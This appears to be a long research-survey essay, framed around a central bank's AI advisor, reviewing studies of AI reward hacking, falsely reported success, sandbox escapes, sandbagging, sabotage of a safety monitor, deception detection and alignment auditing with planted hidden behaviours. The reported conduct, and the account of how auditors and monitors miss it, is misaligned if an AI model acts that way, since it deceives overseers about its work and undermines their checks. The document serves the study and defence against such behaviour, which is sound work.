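Some of these errors already appear in tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own results on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Telling a model not to cheat helps only partly. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5 percent of the time without such an instruction and 20 percent with it. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45 percent of the time without it and 37.5 percent with it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, Opus 4.6 cheated slightly more often when told not to.

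Newer models do much better on some tests. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used forbidden files or credentials in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Models have also become more honest about their code. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) puts the rate of dishonest summaries at 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6.

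This is real progress, but Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also suspected that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its low rate of cheating is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside tests.

Tasks with a clear right answer may also make models look more reliable than they are. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long projects that were difficult to check. The models often left out the hardest parts, then wrote a long list of what they had done, sometimes with checkmarks. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually answered that they hadn't. Greenblatt thinks the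 models' work is improving faster in appearance than in quality. He suspects that training rewarded work that looked finished, and doesn't attribute the problem to deliberate sabotage.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones Greenblatt described in April 2026, and his projects were unusually hard and open-ended. He gave a 70 percent chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year for projects like his, but thought it very likely to persist where even experts disagree about what good work is. The evidence so far on Mythos 5.2 fits this division. Mowshowitz quotes METR, which tests AI systems, as finding the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. But in Anthropic's own tests with biologists and other specialists, the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers that had little to do with the question.

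### Reading the logs as well as the paper

A reviewer can often learn more from how research was done than from the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that run experiments and write papers about them with little or no human help. The researchers invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen the answers in its training data.

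In one experiment, researchers gave 20 or 30 percent of the test examples the wrong label, so a legitimate method could score only about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 percent in 4 of 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or with examples of its own, though it had not looked at the test data. The finished papers didn't always mention the replacements.

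Another experiment tested how the systems choose which results to report. The researchers took five projects from each of a series of runs and reversed their test scores, so that the project with the worst development results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that project before the reversal, but chose it 49 percent of the time afterwards. It was selecting results by their test scores, which inflates the reported score just as picking the best of many backtests does, and readers of its paper would see only the selected result.

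The researchers then tested whether a reviewer could detect such faults. For each of four faults, they collected 200 projects, half of them faulty, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for the fault. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of every step. The ratios in the table, calculated from the model's rates of correct detections and false alarms, show how much more often a sound project passed the review than a faulty one.

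| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Ratio of a pass, paper alone | Ratio with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 1.1 | 3.2 |

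Given only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as guessing. The full record improved its detection of every kind of fault, especially leaked test data, which is often visible in the code. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require logs and code with any AI-written paper. Even so, passing the check for selective reporting would raise the bank's confidence only from 80 to about 90 percent, and the reviewer raised false alarms on 30 percent of the sound projects.

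The study had no human reviewers, who might do better or worse. The researchers planted many of the faults themselves, including the leaked test data, and changed the logs to match. A system that hid a fault would not record it in the log like this. The bank should therefore have its own software keep the log, as some of the trading researchers did.

Someone still has to read the record, and it may be far too long for people. Greenblatt often had one AI review another's work, and found that this helped but had recurring faults. Reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it covered up. Agents that chose their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Runs in which the agent cheated could also get better reviews than runs without cheating, because they looked more successful. The bank's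 staff could avoid some of this by writing the reviewer's instructions themselves, naming the faults to look for, and giving it the logs before the AI's explanation.

### Whether experiments can help with the rest

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about AI-written safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a single number. Work that resembles ordinary science has to agree with experiments or mathematical proofs, and people have a good record of judging it. People check conceptual work, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, mostly by thinking and arguing about it, and their record there is much weaker.

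Carlsmith puts a lot of safety research in the second group. Researchers can run thousands of experiments on an AI model, look inside it, and repeat a surprising result within hours, which biologists and physicists can seldom do. He therefore expects people to be able to check the work of AI systems that are as good at this research as the best humans. Those systems could then run a huge number of experiments on how to check the conceptual work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model's help to tell correct answers from wrong ones. If a checking method works there, people have some reason to trust it on questions without known answers.

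Carlsmith also recommends studying the process that produced a piece of work, not just the work itself. A detective may believe a detailed alibi because an ordinary suspect could not have invented it so quickly, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. To learn whether an AI will be reliable on problems too hard to check, researchers could train it on easy problems and test it on harder ones they can still check. He notes that a scheming AI could spoil this evidence by behaving well until the problems became too hard to check.

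Bowkis and colleagues agree with much of this. Like Carlsmith, they set scheming aside for much of their argument and accept that a safety assessment involves judgments no experiment can settle. Carlsmith concedes that a flaw in such an assessment might leave no chance to try again, whereas a company can start another training run if one fails. He also thinks commercial pressure will help, because sycophancy and cheating make AI less useful for everything else.

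Carlsmith suspects that building the first trustworthy AI researchers will need mostly experimental work, plus a modest effort to combine the results into a judgment of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues disagree, because they think the experiments themselves require judgment. An agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, what situation to create and how to interpret the response, and a mistake in any of these decisions can remain even if the experiment is run perfectly. They also consider combining the results one of the main dangers, because existing methods for breaking a hard question into easier ones, including debate between AIs, have no good way to recombine correlated probabilities.

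The two papers also disagree about what success on easier problems would show. Carlsmith argues that a method that keeps working as checkable problems get harder gives real evidence about the next level of difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure whether the pattern continues once the answers are unknown, so people would need a theory that predicts when it will. Their objection is reasonable, but it applies to almost any inference about a new situation. A method that had worked on twenty different kinds of hard problem would still deserve more trust than one that had worked on two, though how much more depends on whether the twenty have anything in common with the problem that matters.

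Both recommend experiments that could narrow the disagreement. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people can find them with an AI's help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses AI to look for them. But planted errors may be easier to find than accidental ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had learned through RLHF to mislead people.

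The bank could run a small version of these experiments on its panel. Specialists in payment systems would collect old measures of risk that seemed convincing until their faults showed in use, and some that have held up. The AI would write the best case it could for each, with names and dates removed, and economists from other fields would vote without knowing which were sound. If they approved 80 percent of the sound measures and 60 percent of the faulty ones, their approval of hidden fragility would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 and should raise the bank's confidence only from 80 to 84 percent.

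## Models with planted hidden behaviour as tests of auditors

Testing the central bank's panel on old risk measures would show whether it could catch honest mistakes, but not whether it could catch an AI that was trying to mislead it or one whose training had given it an unknown bias. Testing that requires someone to build such an AI and let the panel examine it.

AI safety researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have trained to have a known fault. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know what the fault is try to find it. If they report nothing, they have certainly missed something, whereas the same report on an ordinary model could also mean that the model is sound. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives this as a main reason for the games, since the company audits its models before release and otherwise can't tell whether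 an audit caught everything.

The bank could use these games to estimate how often a misleading teacher would pass, which it has so far had to guess. To calculate the likelihood ratio, it also needs to know how often a sound teacher would pass, but only some of the games include sound models.

### Three teams out of four

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from its reward model (the second model that predicts people's ratings during RLHF). They trained it partly on invented documents, and also trained it not to reveal the aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their techniques included examining the model's internal activity.

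People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had an AI investigator play it many times. A single run found the hidden aim 13 percent of the time, and runs often failed because the investigator fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42 percent. Tools that read the model's internal activity and a search through its training data were key to winning. A central bank that rents its AI from a company would probably have neither. The researchers developed their investigator on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

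### Fourteen behaviours, four ways of training

A single game covers only one fault. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter every user or agree with users who are wrong. Others invent citations about AI safety, slightly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, or give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which worked better.

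The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
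|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with prompts from a second AI | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with prompts from a second AI | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with prompts from a second AI | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of test conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
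| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not help overall when the investigator had to write its own prompts. The investigator never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools made things worse. Altering the target's activity to make it more honest often led it to confess to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The investigator also sometimes misread clear evidence. One target became steadily more excited as a conversation went on, and the records from the other auditing program described this, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

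The target's training mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text continuation had a success rate of 87 percent on the easiest group, so testing it on that group alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

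All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound one. Suppose it would clear 90 percent of sound models. If the bank's AI might have a fault like those in the easiest group, a clean audit is about 1.8 times as likely for a sound AI as for a faulty one, and it raises the bank's confidence that its AI is sound from 80 to 88 percent. For a fault like those in the hardest group, the ratio is about 1.2 and the confidence rises only to 82 percent. Both percentages are too high, since the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. A stronger investigator than Haiku would probably do better.

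### False alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined models that deliberately underperform on tests, which could make a dangerous model look too weak to need safeguards. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. Two of the other three had harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

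The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase, mostly reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They judged one of the five models correctly. They put the chance that each of the three sound models was underperforming above 90 percent, and they were confident that Cedar, which was underperforming on many of its tests, was "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, they could also train the models on a few correct answers. A single worked example raised Cedar's scores so much that they changed their verdict on it, and they became less suspicious of one sound model. But they wavered on the faulty model they had caught before, and finished with two of the five right. They ran out of time to train every model on every test. Later analysis suggests that doing so would probably have corrected two more verdicts.

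| | Sound models cleared | Underperforming models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Second phase | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

In both phases, the auditors cleared a larger share of the faulty models than of the sound ones, so a clearance was evidence that a model was faulty. Taylor and colleagues stress that five models are far too few to estimate a ratio, and the other team was trying hard to fool the auditors. In an easier trial game, similar methods mostly worked, though one of the two underperforming models still went undetected.

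The false alarms are a warning for the bank. A panel that treats oddness as a sign of deceit will reject the concepts it could learn the most from, because a new concept is likely to look odd even if it is right. The staff found the AI's plan perverse by every measure they knew.

Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove underperformance than to detect it. Training on one correct demonstration of a test restored the full ability of both faulty models. It was an unreliable way to detect them, because it sometimes raised the scores of sound models too. The researchers recommend that developers train this way before testing. The bank can't do the same for hidden fragility, because it would need a correct answer to a case like Friday's.

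Auditors do much better when a model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to conceal it. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitors for dangerous AI behaviour, one of them removed everything the program checked for and said the problem was fixed. A human researcher and an AI auditor examined these three models and two harmless ones. Within two hours, the researcher had correctly identified all five and was more than 97 percent sure about each saboteur.

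The AI auditor alone caught only one of the three sabotaging models. It produced about 2,100 test conversations per model and flagged the sabotage in nearly all the conversations where it occurred. But these warnings were lost when it averaged the scores and wrote its overall report, because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the other two sabotaging models by reading the most suspicious conversations. The bank's staff should likewise read the worst individual results for hidden fragility, even if the average result is good.

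### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Auditors might do well in these games only because planted faults are unusually easy to find. This is a concern partly because a detector that Wen and colleagues tried worked on a planted fault but hardly at all on models that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the way a hidden behaviour is planted affects how easily it can be found. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks with four tools that read a model's internal activity.

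One tool, which describes that activity in words, identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average. The rate was 10.8 percent when the researchers had blended the quirk into the model's ordinary training, as might happen by accident, and 16.3 percent when the model had learned the quirk from another quirky model's answers. Which training method was easiest to audit depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. A tool's score on one set of model organisms is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, and the researchers recommend testing every tool on models trained in many ways. Their own models were tiny and the quirks trivial, so the numbers may not carry over to a large model with a serious fault.

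Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, reply that developers should check whether a model organism is realistic before they use it. They propose three criteria:

- The model shows the planted behaviour when it should, and not otherwise.
- It keeps the knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from.
- Its reasoning and internal activity look natural, with no obvious traces of the extra training.

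The usual test checks only whether a model shows its planted behaviour, and a badly damaged model can pass it. Two of the models given false beliefs about baking cakes expressed those beliefs equally often, but one of them repeated itself when asked an ordinary question.

Wang and colleagues then built medical models with a planted bias about patients' sex, age or race, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of them three times each. How well a model met the criteria was related to how easily tools could reveal its bias, but the direction varied. Tools revealed more about race-biased models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about sex-biased models that had kept more conversational ability. Unrealistic training may therefore make faults easier or harder to find, which makes an audit's score hard to interpret and is reason enough to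 use the criteria. Wang and colleagues caution that these are only correlations, and that anyone who optimises a model organism for the criteria may satisfy them without making it more realistic. When nobody has yet seen a fault, there is also no natural example to compare the model organism with.

### Whether the model is really deceiving anyone

A planted fault gives researchers a known answer only if they know what they have planted, which is hard to establish when the fault is deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to get something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as either strategic deception or honesty, and they identify three obstacles.

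First, deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to tell is to see whether it gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers in certain situations may also do so without representing what its users will believe.

A model that lies may also be playing a part. In one benchmark, the model is told that it is a US Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks it about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel and described its own posture. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about Scheurer and colleagues' insider-trading experiment, because the instructions gave the model an elaborate role as a trading bot called Alpha.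 That makes the experiment somewhat weaker evidence that an AI teacher might intend to mislead the bank, although a model that lies in character can still do damage if it trades real money.

Finally, instructions can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Its false statements about its identity were not lies if it believed what it had been told.

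Smith and colleagues had hoped that model organisms would avoid these problems, but concluded that they mostly don't. Ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does but may not change its beliefs. Training on documents about an invented world sometimes gives the model a new belief, but to check whether it has, researchers must use the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model.

This is a serious problem for anyone building a lie detector. It matters less for testing taught concepts, because a gamed concept misleads people whether or not its teacher meant it to. Researchers can avoid the question of motive by writing the rules of an invented world themselves, then checking whether people who learned the concept make the right decision in it. They still would not learn how a teacher with its own aims would behave, particularly if it could tell it was being tested.

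### A testbed for misleading teachers

Suppose researchers invent a banking system in which a failed firm does this much damage:

damage = daily payments × share that customers cannot reroute

In an ordinary failure, the only customers who can't reroute their payments are those with no second account. The honest AI teacher tells people to multiply a firm's payments by the share that customers can't reroute, while the misleading one tells them to use the share from customers with no second account. In the target case, a cyberattack also freezes many of the second accounts held by the large bank's customers. Payments and damage are in billions.

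| | Daily payments | No second account | Cannot reroute | Honest measure | Misleading measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case, clearing firm | 40 | 50% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Ordinary case, large bank | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Target case, clearing firm | 40 | 50% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Target case, large bank | 100 | 10% | 60% | 60 | 10 |

The two measures agree on every ordinary case, so both teachers pass any backtest or held-out test made of ordinary cases, and both give consistent answers. In the target case, someone who can rescue only one firm should choose the large bank, but the misleading measure points to the clearing firm. The learners have the figures they need to see that the bank is the right choice, if they have learned which column to look at.

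A full experiment could run like this:

1. The researchers write about 50 such worlds, each with a different flaw in the misleading concept. In some of them, that concept should be the best scorer from a large search, taught in good faith.
2. For each world, they train an honest and a misleading teacher from the same model, with equally long and fluent lessons. They use several training methods, as Szablewski and colleagues advise, and give some of the honest teachers harmless oddities, like the sound models in the UK game.
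3. They confirm that both teachers in each pair pass the ordinary proxy tests, and replace any pair that these tests can tell apart.
4. Someone outside the team keeps the target cases, so that neither the learners nor the people running the sessions can see them.
5. The researchers assign learners at random to the honest teacher, the misleading teacher or no teacher. All three groups study the same examples.
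6. Learners apply whatever extra check is on trial, such as questioning the teacher for an hour, and say whether they trust the concept. They then decide the target case, with only one attempt.

Comparing the share of correct decisions in each group would show how much the honest lesson helped and how much the misleading one hurt. If the people with no teacher do as well as those with the honest one, the target case was too easy to need the concept. The learners' verdicts would show how well the extra check distinguishes honest teachers from misleading ones. If they trust 45 of the 50 honest teachers and 20 of the 50 misleading ones, the check has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and a pass would raise the bank's confidence in hidden fragility from 80 to 90 percent. If they trust only 5 of the misleading teachers, the ratio is 9 and a pass would raise that confidence to about 97 percent.

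These figures would apply to the bank only if its AI's flaws were about as hard to spot as the planted ones. The researchers can make that more likely by having one team design the flaws and another choose the checks.

### The nearest experiments

A limited search found no published experiment with all of these parts. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest, though its learners were AI models. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each case had ten attributes, and the rule used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to confidently give a false rule based on entirely different attributes.

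The learner, GPT-5.1, saw ten of a model's decisions and wrote a rule to explain them. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the model's decisions.

| What the model had learned to give | Learner saw decisions and explanations | Learner saw decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| True explanations | 81.8% | 73.0% |
| No explanations | 76.4% | 75.0% |
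| False explanations | 73.1% | 75.0% |

True explanations improved results by almost nine points. False ones lowered them by two points on average, which is within the margin of error. They still influenced the learner, which put attributes from the false rule into its own rule more often than chance would explain (21.8 percent against 15.2 percent). Tools that trace which attributes affected a decision added three to five points when explanations were missing or false.

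The small loss is mildly reassuring, but the false teachers had a harder job than the one in the testbed. Their rules were unrelated to the real ones, so the ten visible decisions probably often contradicted them. A misleading concept that fitted all ten would give the learner no such warning. The new cases were also of the same kind as the old ones, so none corresponded to Friday's emergency. Wang and colleagues also re-examined 80 of the models that had learned no explanations and found that the training had damaged their reasoning and conversation, with some giving no reason at all when asked for one.

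*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an older experiment with people. The 1,192 participants rated how strongly they believed true and false news headlines before and after an AI judged them. Some saw only a false verdict, while others also saw an explanation for it written by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. Participants judged each headline separately, so they did not learn a concept or apply one to a later case. Still, the experiment suggests that the bank's staff may be easier to mislead than GPT-5.1 was.

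## Comparing an explanation with the model's internal activity

If a false explanation can persuade the central bank's staff, they may want to compare the AI's explanations with its internal activity. A thought experiment about a vault shows why the AI's answers alone may not be enough.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many sensors and machines that its owners can't operate it. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera would show after any sequence of actions. The owners rate the forecast videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly. Some of those actions stop thieves, but others might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good.

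The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have forecast the video. So the owners train another part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault using the predictor's internal activity. They train it on cases simple enough that they know the answers. This training could produce a direct translator, which works out from the predictor's activity what has happened to the diamond, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe.

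| What happens | A person watching would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer whenever the owners can tell what happened, so a correct answer in such a case has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either reporter. If the owners mislabel 20 of 1,000 videos, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 980, so training that rewards agreement with the labels favours the human simulator.

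The bank's AI could be in the same position. It might name the firms whose failure would do the most damage, or the firms whose failure a good economist would expect to do the most. The two lists are the same for every past crisis that economists understand.

Harder cases help only to a limited extent. Someone could tamper with the camera in a way that would fool other people and then record what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that imitates an observer thorough enough to check for each of the hundred software faults a human might exploit. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the reporter could then imitate the best-informed person the assistants could produce, and the predictor might still contain information that person lacks. Christiano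 and colleagues also consider having people adopt whatever picture of the world predicts the videos best. That picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people could no longer label the cases.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe one plausible way it could fail. They don't claim that training would probably produce a human simulator. Hard cases are still useful to a bank that would accept a method that probably works, because they rule out the simpler simulators.

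The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind the thought experiment, then offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the centre received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, and paid out $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it dealt with every counterexample the centre had listed so far, and the centre then described new ones. The table shows some of the main ideas.

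| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's activity, even when the video stays the same | The reporter uses the activity as a source of random numbers and picks any answer that fits the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | The reporter hides information for the other AI in its wording, or in answers nobody can check |
| Penalise large changes in the answers after small changes in the activity | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
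| Penalise the use of many parts of the activity | Working out what a person would believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Compress the activity until it no longer reveals what a person would see | The compression itself may work by simulating a person |

Some of these failures depend on strong assumptions. The centre isn't sure that the one in the last row is computationally feasible, and it acknowledges that compression seems to make dishonest reporting harder. But all of these proposals already use the predictor's internal activity, so access to that activity doesn't solve the problem by itself. Similarly, the consistency proof showed that a classifier reading a model's activations can satisfy every condition and still miss the truth.

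### A new word for the machine's concept

The vault's owners already know what a diamond is, but people learn a taught concept from the AI, which might choose its plan by one quantity and teach them another. The bank would like to get a description of the quantity the AI uses and then test that description.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a method that could help. They worked with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model:

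1. They collected answers that shared a feature, such as being one sentence long, along with ordinary answers for contrast.
2. They added a request with an invented word to each question, asking for that kind of answer.
3. They trained only the list of numbers that represents the new word, until the word made the model produce the feature. The rest of the model stayed fixed.
4. They asked the model for synonyms of the word, or put a dozen questions to it and had a stronger model summarise the replies.
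5. They replaced the word with the synonym or summary and measured how much of its effect remained. They call this step plug-in evaluation.

In the table, 100 percent means answers showed the feature as strongly as the training examples did, and 0 percent means they were no different from usual.

| Feature | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
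| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words, although nobody had trained the model to describe the words. The method can also name features that people have no word for. One new word stood for answers that a stronger model would give a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead.

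Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for descriptions that worked on the model but made no sense to people. One was "lack", a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the researchers had first taken the synonym for a mistake. The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Another machine-only synonym, "unrivaled", made the answers more flattering.

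Other synonyms seem to be left over from training. The researchers started each new word with the numbers of an existing word. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Plug-in evaluation showed that these had almost no effect on the answers.

The bank could train a new word on examples of firms the AI would rescue and firms it would not, then compare the AI's description of the word with the lesson on hidden fragility. It would then need to test the description on its staff as well as on the AI, because a term like "lack" would pass the AI's test without teaching the staff anything. A failure would be harder to interpret because, as *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* notes, nobody yet knows under what conditions a model can describe a word it has learned this way.

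### Translating activity into English

Schut and colleagues could locate AlphaZero's concept vectors but could not put them into words. Anthropic has built a tool that tries to do this for language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer and one word. Call this list of numbers h.
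2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild h. Call its attempt ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The training minimises the reconstruction loss, and the researchers report success as the share of the variation in the activations that the tool recovers:

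loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

share recovered = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A tool that always predicted the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If predicting the average gives a squared error of 10 and the tool's squared error is 3, the tool scores 0.7.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English. In some early runs, they turned into garbled text while the share recovered kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text, which brings the share recovered to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then penalise the verbalizer for departing far from that style. By the end of training, the share is between 0.6 and 0.8. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French lowers it only slightly, so the copies don't seem to be passing information in a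 private code.

The tool has revealed things that models left out of their answers. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer while reading the question, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro it had been told to avoid and added a line to its code claiming it had used none. The descriptions suggested it was trying to mislead a grader.

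Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read the tool's descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript. The tool flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts. But in a test about blackmail, the tool found suspicion less often than the model voiced it, because the random points mostly missed the relevant passage. If the bank checked only a few points and found no suspicion, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model had none.

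Many details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training. Claims were more often right when they concerned broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. They could measure the error rate only for claims about the text, because there is no record of a model's thoughts against which to check the other claims.

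### Asking questions of the activity

If the bank has a specific question, such as whether the governor's complaints influenced the AI's scores, it could use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) give the model under study a prompt and record its activations at the last ten positions. They rescale these and add them to the oracle's own activations at ten placeholder positions, followed by a question in plain English. The oracle has learned from about a million examples of activations paired with suitable answers.

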